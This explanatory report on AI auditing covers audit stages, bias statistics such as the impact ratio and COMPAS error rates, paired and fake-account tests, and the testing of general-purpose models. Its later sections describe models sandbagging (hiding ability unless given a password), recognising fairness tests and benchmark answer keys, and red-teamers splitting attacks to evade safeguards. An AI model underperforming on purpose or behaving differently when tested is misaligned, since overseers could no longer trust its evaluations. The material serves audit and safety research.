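# Auditing AI systems: who does it, how it works and how it could be made faster

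## What an AI audit is and how one proceeds

In an AI audit, auditors assess an AI system, or the company or public agency behind it, against stated criteria and report a reasoned conclusion to people outside the team that built the system. The practice is modeled on financial auditing, in which an outside accountant checks a company's books so that investors don't have to take the company's word for them. AI audits cover either systems that help make decisions about people, such as tools that rank job applicants, or the general-purpose models behind chatbots and software agents, along with the companies that train those models.

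Much of the formal vocabulary of AI auditing comes from accountancy, in particular from *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) for examining anything other than past financial accounts. Under this standard, a responsible party answers for what is being examined. In an AI audit, this is normally the auditee, the company or agency that built or runs the system. The auditor gathers evidence and judges it against criteria, which may be a law, a technical standard, a company policy or a public claim. Without criteria, the auditor would have only measurements. The auditor then writes a conclusion for the intended users, the people who will rely on it. If the conclusion never leaves the development team, the work is ordinary quality control rather than an audit.

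In an invented example, a company called Norvale sells software that scores job applications from 0 to 100. A hospital group uses it and interviews applicants who score above 70. Norvale tells its customers that the tool treats men and women alike, and the hospital group wants to know whether that is true. Norvale is the auditee and an outside firm is the auditor. The criterion comes from Norvale's claim, and the evidence comes from test results and documents. The hospital group relies on the conclusion, and a regulator or a rejected applicant might also rely on it.

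### What audits are for

The main argument for auditing is that outsiders cannot check what companies say. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more information would not solve this for the most capable models, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. An auditor can read the confidential material and publish only the conclusion. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have some stake in the answer. The argument still applies to Norvale, because it will not give its training data to every customer and few hospital groups could make sense of the data.

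A regulator can use an audit's conclusion as evidence that a company is complying with the law. Buyers can rely on one shared audit instead of each paying for their own. Insurers need verified information to set a price, and Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether. All three have to trust the auditor, because the conclusion depends on facts that the report leaves out. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls this "evidence-laundering", though he does not mean it as an accusation.

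Audits can also find faults before they do harm, or before they do more. Between August 2023 and May 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited providers of AI hiring tools. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and some guessed a person's gender or ethnicity, sometimes from the name alone. The ICO made 296 recommendations, and the companies accepted 97% in full and the rest in part. These companies had agreed to be audited, so they may have been more willing to accept advice than companies that would have refused.

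### Evaluations, red teaming, impact assessments and certificates

Policymakers and practitioners often treat auditing, evaluation, red teaming and impact assessment as interchangeable, according to *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group. In a talk on the same work, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen warned that, as a result, a legislature can pass a requirement that looks meaningful but achieves little.

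An evaluation is a test of what a model or system does. For example, someone feeds Norvale's tool 1,000 applications and records the scores. The scores are part of the evidence for an audit, but the auditor still has to decide whether they satisfy a criterion. Shlegeris similarly distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence, and doubts that the same organisations should do both, since they require different skills.

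Red teaming is testing by people or programs that actively try to make a system fail or cause harm. Bogen points out that it can be used to discover harms that nobody foresaw or to test a particular safeguard. An organisation needs a broad mix of testers with few restrictions for the first aim, but may do better with specialists and a fixed protocol for the second. An impact assessment analyses whom a system might harm and how to reduce that harm, and the system's developer or user usually writes it. Auditors may examine the assessment, as the ICO did when it checked whether providers had completed the data protection impact assessments that UK law requires for high-risk processing.

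An audit may lead to a certificate. But Mökander and colleagues (2023) stress in *Auditing large language models* that auditing is not the same as certification, which requires a standard fixed in advance and institutions that protect the integrity of the process.

To resolve the confusion, Bogen proposes asking what an exercise is for before arguing about its name. The CDT survey identifies four goals: to inform people about a system's characteristics and risks, to evaluate whether the system or its safeguards are adequate, to communicate the findings to those affected, and to change what companies do. Assessments also differ in how independent the assessor is and how narrowly the assessor defines the question. The table applies the survey's four degrees of scope to a hiring tool.

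| Scope | What the assessor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Looks for harms without a closed list | Lets recruiters and jobseekers try the tool and report anything troubling |
| Structured | Works through a defined set of harms | Checks discrimination, privacy and accuracy in turn |
| Focused | Investigates one harm by several methods | Studies the treatment of career breaks through tests and interviews |
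| Specific | Applies one metric or requirement | Calculates whether women pass at 80% of the men's rate or better |

Audits tend to be specific because they need criteria, and this limits what they find. Bogen's example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires independent audits of automated hiring tools on a particular measure of bias. The results can be compared between organisations, but the method is poorly suited to finding new forms of discrimination.

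### Who audits, how sure they are and what they see

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sorts audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself, as when Norvale's compliance staff review the work of its engineers. In a second-party audit, a customer examines its supplier, as when the hospital group sends its own analysts to Norvale. In a third-party audit, an outside body with no stake in the result, such as a certification firm or a regulator, examines the organisation.

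Internal audits can be thorough, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders do not see them as credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. Third-party auditors differ in how independent they are of the developer. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes those the developer selects or pays from independent ones, such as public bodies and academics.

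Assurance is the justified confidence that an audit gives to those who rely on it. The IAASB defines two levels, neither of which is a guarantee. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of passing a materially false claim to an acceptably low level, and then states that Norvale's tool meets the agreed test. Limited assurance leaves a greater risk, and the auditor states only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the tool fails the test. A firm that spent two weeks reading Norvale's own test reports might honestly offer limited assurance, but not reasonable assurance. For developers of the most capable models, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels.

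How sure an auditor can be depends heavily on their access to the system. With black-box access, the auditor can only enter inputs and read outputs, for example by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the first name. With grey-box access, the auditor can also see some of the internal workings. At Norvale, these might include the separate sub-scores for education and experience that the tool adds up to get the total it displays. With white-box access, the auditor can see all of the workings, including the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behaviour. The auditor could then trace which phrases in an application lowered a score. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access to the material around the model, such as code, documentation, training data and the results of internal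 tests. This might reveal that Norvale's tool had learned from the past decisions of one employer that hired few women.

The meaning of "white-box access" also varies. Brundage and colleagues include training data, whereas in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) white-box access typically excludes it. Mökander and colleagues extend the term to a company's facilities, documents and personnel. A reader therefore learns little from the label alone, which is a good reason for auditors to disclose exactly what access and methods they used, as Casper and colleagues demand.

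### The stages of an audit

Stein and colleagues divide an audit into three steps: developing it, collecting evidence and judging the evidence. ISO gives a longer sequence, from first contact with the auditee to follow-up. In the Norvale audit described next, all the figures are invented.

The auditor first settles the scope. The audit covers version 3.2 of the scoring tool, as the hospital group uses it to shortlist nurses and clerks. The auditor excludes a newer module that scores video interviews, and records the exclusion and the reason for it. Scope matters because, as Brundage and colleagues warn, a narrow one can let a company technically keep its commitments while serious risks go unexamined.

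Next the parties agree on criteria and access, and put both in a contract. The auditor will test the claim of equal treatment with the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. A ratio below 0.80 counts as a failure. The parties set this threshold before anyone has seen a result, so neither can choose one to suit the result. Norvale grants black-box access to the tool, provides a year of anonymised records and its design documents, and lets the auditor interview six employees.

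The auditor then collects evidence. The ICO's teams read policies, design documents and system specifications, and interviewed compliance and technical staff. Norvale's auditor does the same and also runs tests. In the records, 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women scored above 70. Tests with paired applications show that the tool deducts points for gaps in employment. An engineer confirms in an interview that nobody had checked which applicants tend to have such gaps.

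To judge this evidence, the auditor first calculates the impact ratio. The men's rate is 30% and the women's 21%, so the ratio is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70, below the threshold. The auditor must also decide whether the sample is large enough and whether the tested version matches the one the hospital group runs.

Norvale now receives a draft and may correct factual errors. The company shows that 50 of the women's records were dummy entries from its own engineers, none of which scored above 70. The true rate for women is 210 of 950, or 22.1%, which raises the ratio to 0.74, but the tool still fails. Norvale also asks the auditor to call the shortfall "minor", and the auditor refuses because that is a judgement, not a factual correction. Brundage and colleagues recommend documenting such exchanges and, where appropriate, including them in the final record, so that readers can see what the company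 objected to and how the auditor responded.

The report sets out the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusion, the reasoning behind it and the recommendations. Norvale's board gets the full report, and customers get a summary with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. The auditor concludes that version 3.2 does not meet the agreed test of equal treatment, and recommends that Norvale drop the deduction for employment gaps.

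In the follow-up, Norvale releases version 3.3 without the deduction, and the auditor repeats the test and finds a ratio of 0.91. That result applies only to version 3.3 and this hospital group's applicants. The ICO describes its findings as a "snapshot in time", and went back to some of the companies where significant risks remained. The problem is worse with general-purpose models, where Brundage and colleagues think a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

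### Governance, model and application

The Norvale audit dealt mainly with one product in one setting. Mökander and colleagues argue that auditors of large language models (the text-generating models behind chatbots) need to examine three things.

A governance audit examines the organisation that develops the model. Auditors review its quality management, establish who is responsible for what, and create a record of how the model was developed. For this they need full access to the company's documents and staff. Such an audit can expose careless procedures, but nobody can foresee from procedures alone all the risks that emerge once a system is in use, and a company with orderly records may still release a biased tool.

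A model audit examines a model after its initial training and before anyone adapts it to a particular use. Mökander and colleagues suggest testing at least its performance, its robustness to unexpected inputs, how hard it is to extract training data from it, and its truthfulness. They acknowledge that a model that scores well on TruthfulQA, a truthfulness benchmark of 817 questions across 38 domains, may still be unreliable in a specialised field. Model audits also miss harms that depend on context. For example, what counts as unjust discrimination differs between jurisdictions, so an auditor can say little about it before knowing where and for what purpose someone will use the model.

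An application audit examines whether a product's purpose is lawful and fits the model's intended use, and then how the product affects people over time. Auditors often need only black-box access. Each audit covers only one product, however, and auditors may struggle to trace indirect effects or to find the source of a fault when it lies in the training data of a model that another company built.

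The proposal therefore uses each audit to inform the others: known limits of the model inform the application audit, and logs from the application inform the next version of the model. Mökander and colleagues would require governance and model audits for all providers of large language models, and use application audits more selectively. Brundage and colleagues add that auditing a single model is not enough, because a developer runs many versions at once, including internal ones with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor who examines only the best-behaved version may therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the company.

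### What is in dispute

The main disagreement is over who should do this work. Some want private auditors, for-profit and non-profit, working under public licence and supervision. Others want government examiners, at least where the possible harm is grave and the information is too sensitive to give to private auditors. Another group relies on researchers and journalists who test systems without the company's permission and so have no contract to lose. Others would let developers lead, because they know their systems best and can act on a finding before release. Some doubt that anyone should rely heavily on audits, because an auditor who looks too narrowly, or who hopes to be hired again, may reassure the public about an unsafe system.

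## How auditors test systems that make decisions about people

Auditors test hiring, lending, benefits and similar systems in four main ways. They can analyse decisions a system has already made, send it pairs of cases that differ in one attribute, use it through fake accounts, or review the data and documents behind it. Each method needs different access and can miss different problems.

### Past decisions and the impact ratio

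To analyse past decisions, an auditor needs records of who applied, what the system decided and which group each person belongs to. The company or agency usually holds these records, so the auditor needs either its cooperation or a legal right to see them. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) analysed about 497,000 records from Barcelona Activa, a city employment agency that uses commercial software to find and shortlist candidates. The records covered five years of real decisions.

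The usual measure for such records is the impact ratio, which Norvale's auditor used. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which sets out the calculations for the city's bias-audit law, gives the formula:

impact ratio = (selected ÷ applicants in one group) ÷ (selected ÷ applicants in the most selected group)

US enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) as evidence of adverse impact. This threshold is not the legal standard for discrimination. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes the federal employment regulator's description of it as "merely a rule of thumb".

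Suppose 500 people from group A and 150 from group B apply for jobs, and a screening tool selects 200 from group A and 45 from group B.

- Rate for A: 200 ÷ 500 = 0.40
- Rate for B: 45 ÷ 150 = 0.30
- Impact ratio: 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75

The tool seems to fail the four-fifths test, but group B is so small that a few different decisions would have changed the ratio noticeably. The auditor therefore calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. The standard method for a ratio is to calculate the interval for its logarithm and then convert back.

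- Standard error: √(1/45 − 1/150 + 1/200 − 1/500) = √0.01856 = 0.136
- Logarithm of the ratio: ln 0.75 = −0.288
- Interval on the log scale: −0.288 ± 1.96 × 0.136, or −0.555 to −0.021
- Interval for the ratio: e^−0.555 to e^−0.021, or about 0.57 to 0.98

The interval excludes 1 but includes 0.80, so the auditor can reject the hypothesis that the tool selects both groups at the same rate but cannot tell whether the ratio is below the four-fifths threshold. If each group's selection rate stayed the same, the auditor would need about 17 times as many applicants, some 11,000 in all, to bring the whole interval below 0.80. Galdón-Clavell reports the ratio, a significance test and the group sizes together, so readers can see how large a gap is and how strongly the data support it.

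Even a precise ratio does not show what causes a disparity. Barcelona Activa's records contained nothing about candidates' qualifications, skills or experience, so Galdón-Clavell could not determine how much of any disparity came from the pool of candidates, the software or the staff who drew up the shortlists.

### Missing data, pooled data and the choice of groups

Suppose that another 100 people applied to the same tool without stating their group, and that it selected 35 of them. If all 35 belonged to group A and the 65 rejected applicants to group B, the impact ratio would drop from 0.75 to 0.48. If all 35 belonged to B and the other 65 to A, B would have the higher selection rate, at 43% against 35% for A. Both extremes are unlikely, but an auditor cannot rule them out from the records, even though only 13% of applicants in this example are missing a label. In Barcelona, 24% of records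 lacked gender. The NYCLU, a New York civil liberties group, describes a bias audit that covered 10 million job applications and left out almost 40 million more because the applicants' race was unknown. After allowing for applicants with missing labels, Gerchick and colleagues found that the ratios of many passing tools could fall below four-fifths.

An auditor who has no labels can use software to group similar cases and look for clusters that the system treats unusually. The auditor still has to find out who is in those clusters. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) applied such a tool to an algorithm used by DUO, the Dutch agency that administers student grants.

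Pooling data from several employers can create a gap or hide one. The figures from the worked example could have come from two employers:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected |
|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 150 of 300 (50%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Employer 2 | 50 of 200 (25%) | 30 of 120 (25%) |
| Both together | 200 of 500 (40%) | 45 of 150 (30%) |

Each employer selects both groups at the same rate. The ratio is 0.75 only because most of group B applied to the more selective employer. Pooled figures can also look fair when one employer favours group A and another favours group B, because the two biases cancel out. New York's rule lets an employer rely on pooled data if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool, so readers may learn little about that employer's hiring from a published ratio.

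Totals can mislead within one organisation too. Women were 51.5% of Barcelona Activa's registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for full-time jobs, the agency shortlisted 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men, a ratio of 0.76. The two comparisons cover different stages of hiring, so the contrast is not due only to combining the data, but an auditor who looked only at total hires would have missed the gap in shortlisting.

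The choice of groups matters just as much. In an illustration in New York's rule, the impact ratio for women is 0.979 and the lowest for any racial group is 0.84. When the same applicants are sorted by race and sex together, the ratio for Native American women is 0.789. But the tool selected seven of only 17 Native American women, and one more selection would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The rule allows auditors to exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data from the ratio calculations. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) objects that these are often the people most vulnerable to bias. Both this objection and the concern about small samples are reasonable, and an auditor can address them by publishing the small group's numbers with a warning about their precision.

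Combined groups matter because a system may look acceptable for each sex and each race separately but work badly for a group such as Black women, as the Gender Shades study found with commercial face-analysis software. Small groups also produce false alarms. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) tested several techniques for making models fairer. When a technique narrowed a gap by race or by sex, results for the combined groups got worse in some way 69.9% of the time. But rerunning an unmodified model with a different random seed and sample produced the same pattern 55.0% of the time, so without that baseline a reader would blame the techniques for what was mostly noise.

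For tools that give scores, New York's method compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) object in *Local Law 144* that this ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. If half the men and half the women score above the median but the top tenth are all men, the ratio of the two shares is 1.00, which indicates no disparity, yet an employer who interviews only the top tenth will interview no women.

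### Error rates and the COMPAS dispute

The impact ratio does not measure whether the decisions were right. An auditor who later learns the outcomes, such as whether borrowers repaid, can count the mistakes for each group. When a system predicts a bad outcome, such as default, a false positive is a borrower it flagged who repaid, and a false negative is a borrower it cleared who defaulted.

- False positive rate = false positives ÷ everyone in the group for whom the outcome did not occur
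- False negative rate = false negatives ÷ everyone in the group for whom it did

This requires outcome data, which are often incomplete because of the decisions. For example, a lender never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, a score sold by Northpointe that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. It kept only the people scored before trial and matched their scores with their later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts below. "Flagged" means a medium or high score, and "reoffended" generally means a new arrest within two years.

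| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 805 ÷ 1,795 = 45% | 349 ÷ 1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate | 532 ÷ 1,901 = 28% | 461 ÷ 966 = 48% |
| Share of flagged who reoffended | 1,369 ÷ 2,174 = 63% | 505 ÷ 854 = 59% |

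ProPublica called the score biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged. Northpointe replied that flagged defendants in both groups were about equally likely to reoffend, as the last row shows. This property is called predictive parity. Other critics of ProPublica pointed to a closely related property, calibration, which means that people with the same score are equally likely to reoffend whatever their group.

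Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides had described the data correctly and that no score could have satisfied both. The reason is that the base rates, the shares of each group that reoffended, were different: 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The quantities are tied together by an equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

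Here p is the base rate, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ.

A score can be equally reliable for two groups and still have very different false positive rates. In an invented example, a score flags 65% of future reoffenders in both groups, and 60% of its flags are correct in both. Among 1,000 people with a base rate of 51%, meaning that 510 reoffend, it correctly flags about 332. Since those are 60% of all flags, it also wrongly flags about 221 of the 490 others, a false positive rate of 45%. Among 1,000 people with a base rate of 39%, it correctly flags about 254 and wrongly flags about 169 of the 610 others, a false positive rate of 28%. Only equal base rates or perfect predictions would entirely remove the conflict between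 equal reliability and equal false positive rates.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) partly gets around this problem by adjusting the COMPAS data to produce calibrated scores and separate "high" and "low" labels that have equal error rates. But Chouldechova's equation implies that a "high" label then means a different chance of reoffending in each group.

People still disagree about which measure of fairness matters. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica argued that a score can serve judges well and still look very different to defendants whom it wrongly marks as future criminals. An auditor cannot settle this disagreement with more data, because it depends on which mistakes matter most and who should bear them. The audit criteria therefore need to specify the measure as well as the threshold.

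*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error in the data that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, although it had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. The records also count arrests rather than crimes, so if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, every measure in the table is distorted.

### Paired tests

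Past decisions can show a gap in outcomes between groups but not what caused it. A paired test isolates one possible cause by submitting two cases that differ in only one attribute. According to *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), economists at the US housing department developed the approach in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Researchers later sent employers matched CVs under different names. Auditors can run the test on an AI system with only black-box access, but they need permission or some other way to submit many cases.

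Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran such a test on 14 language models. They took 6,006 real job advertisements and made four pairs of fictitious candidates for each, giving 24,024 pairs per model. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

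Pairs in which both candidates get the same answer don't show a preference, so the researchers used McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs in which the answers differ. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, only the white candidate got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the Black candidate did in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.12% of all pairs. The test statistic is (|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443), or about 186, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 percentage points, though two of those results were no longer significant after a correction for testing so many models. A buyer can therefore learn little about a model from an audit of its predecessor.

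The test provides weaker evidence if more than one thing changes. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model's average estimate was 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. But the men's CVs also contained words such as "decisive" where the women's had words such as "empathetic". When the researchers gave both versions the same wording on 300 CVs, the name, title and pronouns alone still made a detectable difference in some cases. In those cases, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. Results also depend on what the model is asked to produce. Most of the newer models in the test by Gao and colleagues favoured women when deciding whom to interview.

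The way an auditor presents a case can affect the result as much as the person's demographic group. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five current models on job applications, loan files and emergency patients, changing only the names. They compared ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction. Candidates listed first in a ranking gained 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any demographic effect in the rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran caution that their result does not certify the models as fair, because the study used only 12 basic profiles in each field and could not exclude small effects.

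Paired tests also miss discrimination that results from something other than the attribute the auditor changes. Swapping names on otherwise identical applications would not have exposed Norvale's deduction for employment gaps, because both versions would have had the same gaps.

### Fake accounts

Some systems respond to a person's history rather than to a single form. For example, a housing website may choose which homes or advertisements to show based on what a visitor has viewed before. To test such systems, auditors create fake accounts, often called sock puppets, and use software to make each one browse like a different kind of person. The accounts then make the same request, and the auditors compare the results. In *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, Asplund, Eslami and colleagues used this method to build profiles associated with particular demographic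 groups. The method requires only ordinary user access, although a platform's terms may forbid it.

The main weakness of tests with fake accounts is their lack of realism. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a study of advertising to minors on TikTok, had to keep the platform from banning its accounts, and cost limited it to four topics, one location and ten days. Each fake teenager had a single interest, whereas real teenagers have several, and the platform may treat a new account differently from one with years of history. The results also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) spent about nine person-months repeating earlier tests and found that the situation had changed significantly in three years.

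AI agents may make such tests cheaper. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes agents that take on personas drawn from survey data and react to each item on a live platform. The agents have their own biases, so the researchers compare results within the same persona, where those biases should cancel out. Even a realistic agent shows only what the platform displays to that account, not how many real people are affected or why the platform selected those items.

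### Data and documents

Reviewing data and documents needs the most cooperation because it depends on outside-the-box access. Auditors can rarely establish much from code alone. Sandvig and colleagues point out that auditors should not expect to find a line telling the program to discriminate by race, and that an algorithm may cause harm only when it runs on a particular set of data.

A review can, however, uncover things that no outcome statistic would show. In Barcelona, the review found that staff could filter candidates by sex and age, and that nobody recorded when they did so or which keywords they searched for. The vendor did not disclose how its software matched or ranked people. The data contained no candidates aged 55 or over, who make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. They may never have registered, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have deleted their records when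 preparing the data. An impact ratio would have missed their absence because it compares only the people in the data.

Auditors cannot use documents in place of tests, but they also need more than tests. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that a purely mathematical view of bias is not enough to prevent discriminatory outcomes.

### Passing a test without changing practice

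A company can sometimes pass an audit without changing how its tool treats people, by supplying data from whichever period, employers or version of the tool give the best figures. Gerchick and colleagues call this "discrimination-hacking", by analogy with researchers who try analyses until one gives the result they want. Auditors can guard against this by choosing the data themselves.

A harder problem is that the company may recognise the auditor's queries and answer them differently from everyone else's. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) mentions criticism of a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm, which behaved differently before and during the research. Such a difference does not prove that the company meant to mislead, but an auditor who relies on queries alone may never notice it.

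Recent statistical research examines what an auditor could still conclude in that situation. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) defines an audit as manipulation-proof only if all the models the company could be running, given its answers so far, have nearly the same level of unfairness. This strict standard is difficult to meet with flexible models, because two of them can give the same answers to every audit question but different answers elsewhere.

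Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the auditor independently collect cases with known correct answers. A company that alters its answers to look fair will get some of these cases wrong, and the auditor treats too many errors as a sign of manipulation. They prove that the cases must stay secret, because a company that knows what the auditor expects can always find answers that look both fair and honest. Secrecy reduces but does not eliminate the unfairness a company can hide, and the auditor must set the error threshold high enough to avoid accusing honest companies. The method also assumes that correct answers exist, which is reasonable for whether a borrower repaid but much less so for who deserved an interview.

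Language models may recognise a test even if nobody has set them up to do so. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models candidates who were identical except for their names, the models ranked them all equal every time. The models also ranked candidates equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties were not evidence of racial fairness. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models usually answered that it was a test of fairness or bias. When the researchers disguised the test by mixing stronger and weaker candidates, the models volunteered that it was a fairness or bias test only 2% of the time.

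Ideally, an auditor would compare the answers the company gives in the audit with those its ordinary users received. This requires records that the company could not have altered.

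## How auditors examine general-purpose models and their developers

A hiring tool does one job, so its auditor can list in advance which decisions to check. A general-purpose model may write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer by itself, and nobody can test everything it might do. Auditors therefore start from a specific way the model could cause serious harm. They also need to examine the company that developed it.

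### Testing a model step by step

Suppose a fictional developer, Velmar, is about to release a new model. Velmar claims that the model, with its safeguards on, does not meaningfully help people without security training break into company networks.

The auditor first states the threat in detail, because "cyber risk" alone is too vague to show which test results matter. In this example, the attacker is one person with a laptop, no training and a few days to spare, and the target is a small firm with ordinary defences. A full audit would cover many such threats. Brundage and colleagues group them into deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, failures of information security, and harms from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence.

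The auditor next chooses tasks that represent the threat. Velmar's auditor builds 50 practice networks that resemble those of small firms, and keeps them private. Public benchmarks are less reliable for this purpose. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes how a model can recognise a benchmark and look up its answer key, in which case the score partly measures skill at web research.

The auditor then tries to elicit the model's full ability, since a first attempt often understates it. This means turning off the safeguards, supplying suitable tools, varying the instructions and letting the model try repeatedly, as a real attacker would. Reporting only the success rate for a single try can badly understate the danger. If the model has a 10% chance of breaking into a network on each try, and the tries are independent, it has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of succeeding at least once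 in ten tries.

A model might also hide its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) imitated this by training models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Changing the prompt did not reliably bring out the hidden ability, but training the model on a single correct answer to a question from the same test did so in every case. Taylor and colleagues warn that the ability might be harder to bring out if a model was hiding it to pursue a goal of its own.

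Auditors also need a baseline to interpret a score. Velmar's auditor asks 40 untrained volunteers to attack a practice network with only a search engine, and another 40 to attack it with the model's help. Four people (10%) succeed in the first group and 14 (35%) in the second. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 to 42 percentage points, so the model very probably helps, but the auditor can't tell whether it helps a little or a lot. Using Velmar's previous model as the baseline costs less. If that model breaks into just as many of the 50 networks and has been on sale for a year, releasing the new one may add little risk. However, any mistake in assessing the old model carries over to the assessment of the new one.

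Since the model helps novices, Velmar's claim now depends on its safeguards: training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and monitoring accounts. The auditor turns these back on, and red-teamers try to get past them, for example by splitting an attack into harmless-looking parts. By switching individual safeguards on and off, they can learn whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter, which someone who stole the model could leave out.

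Finally, the auditor judges what the results imply for real use. When an audit finds a failure, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asks whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would behave there as it did in the test. It also advises caution in interpreting how often failures appear in searches designed to find them. If Velmar's red-teamers succeed in 3 of 200 attempts with their most promising tricks, that does not mean 1.5% of all harmful requests would succeed.

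### What a clean result can prove

If the red-teamers find nothing, the auditor has to decide how much that is worth. Suppose the auditor sends Velmar's protected model 1,000 harmful requests and it refuses them all. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^1000. The usual convention is to ask how high p could be before that chance falls to 5%:

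(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If an auditor runs n tests and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as roughly 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a thousand clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million uses. According to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, an auditor needs 299 clean tests to rule out a failure rate of 1% with the same confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about 3 million.

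These figures hold only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of the same 20 requests provide much less evidence than a thousand separate requests. If real attackers use a trick that is missing from the test set, the auditor cannot put an upper limit on how often it works.

Kaur argues that some critics go too far in concluding that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. A benchmark of ordinary size can provide good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones, which include many of the catastrophes that worry auditors most. If a model passes all 520 tests in a benchmark, for example, the odds that its failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of almost 14, while the odds that it is 0.05% rather than 0.1% rise by a factor of only 1.3.

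When failures are rare, making a test better at separating safe systems from unsafe ones adds more evidence than making it larger. In Kaur's illustration, a red-teaming campaign would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it doesn't break a system, the odds that the system is safe rise ninefold. Suppose an auditor instead used a fixed list of prompts, and unsafe systems failed on 0.1% of them and safe systems on 0.05%. The auditor would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to get the same evidence. But if the campaign would also break 85% of safe systems, not breaking a system raises the odds only 1.5 times. Interpreting a red team's findings therefore requires knowing how often it would break safe systems as well as unsafe ones. To estimate both rates, someone has to try the red team's methods on systems whose faults are already known.

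### Auditing games

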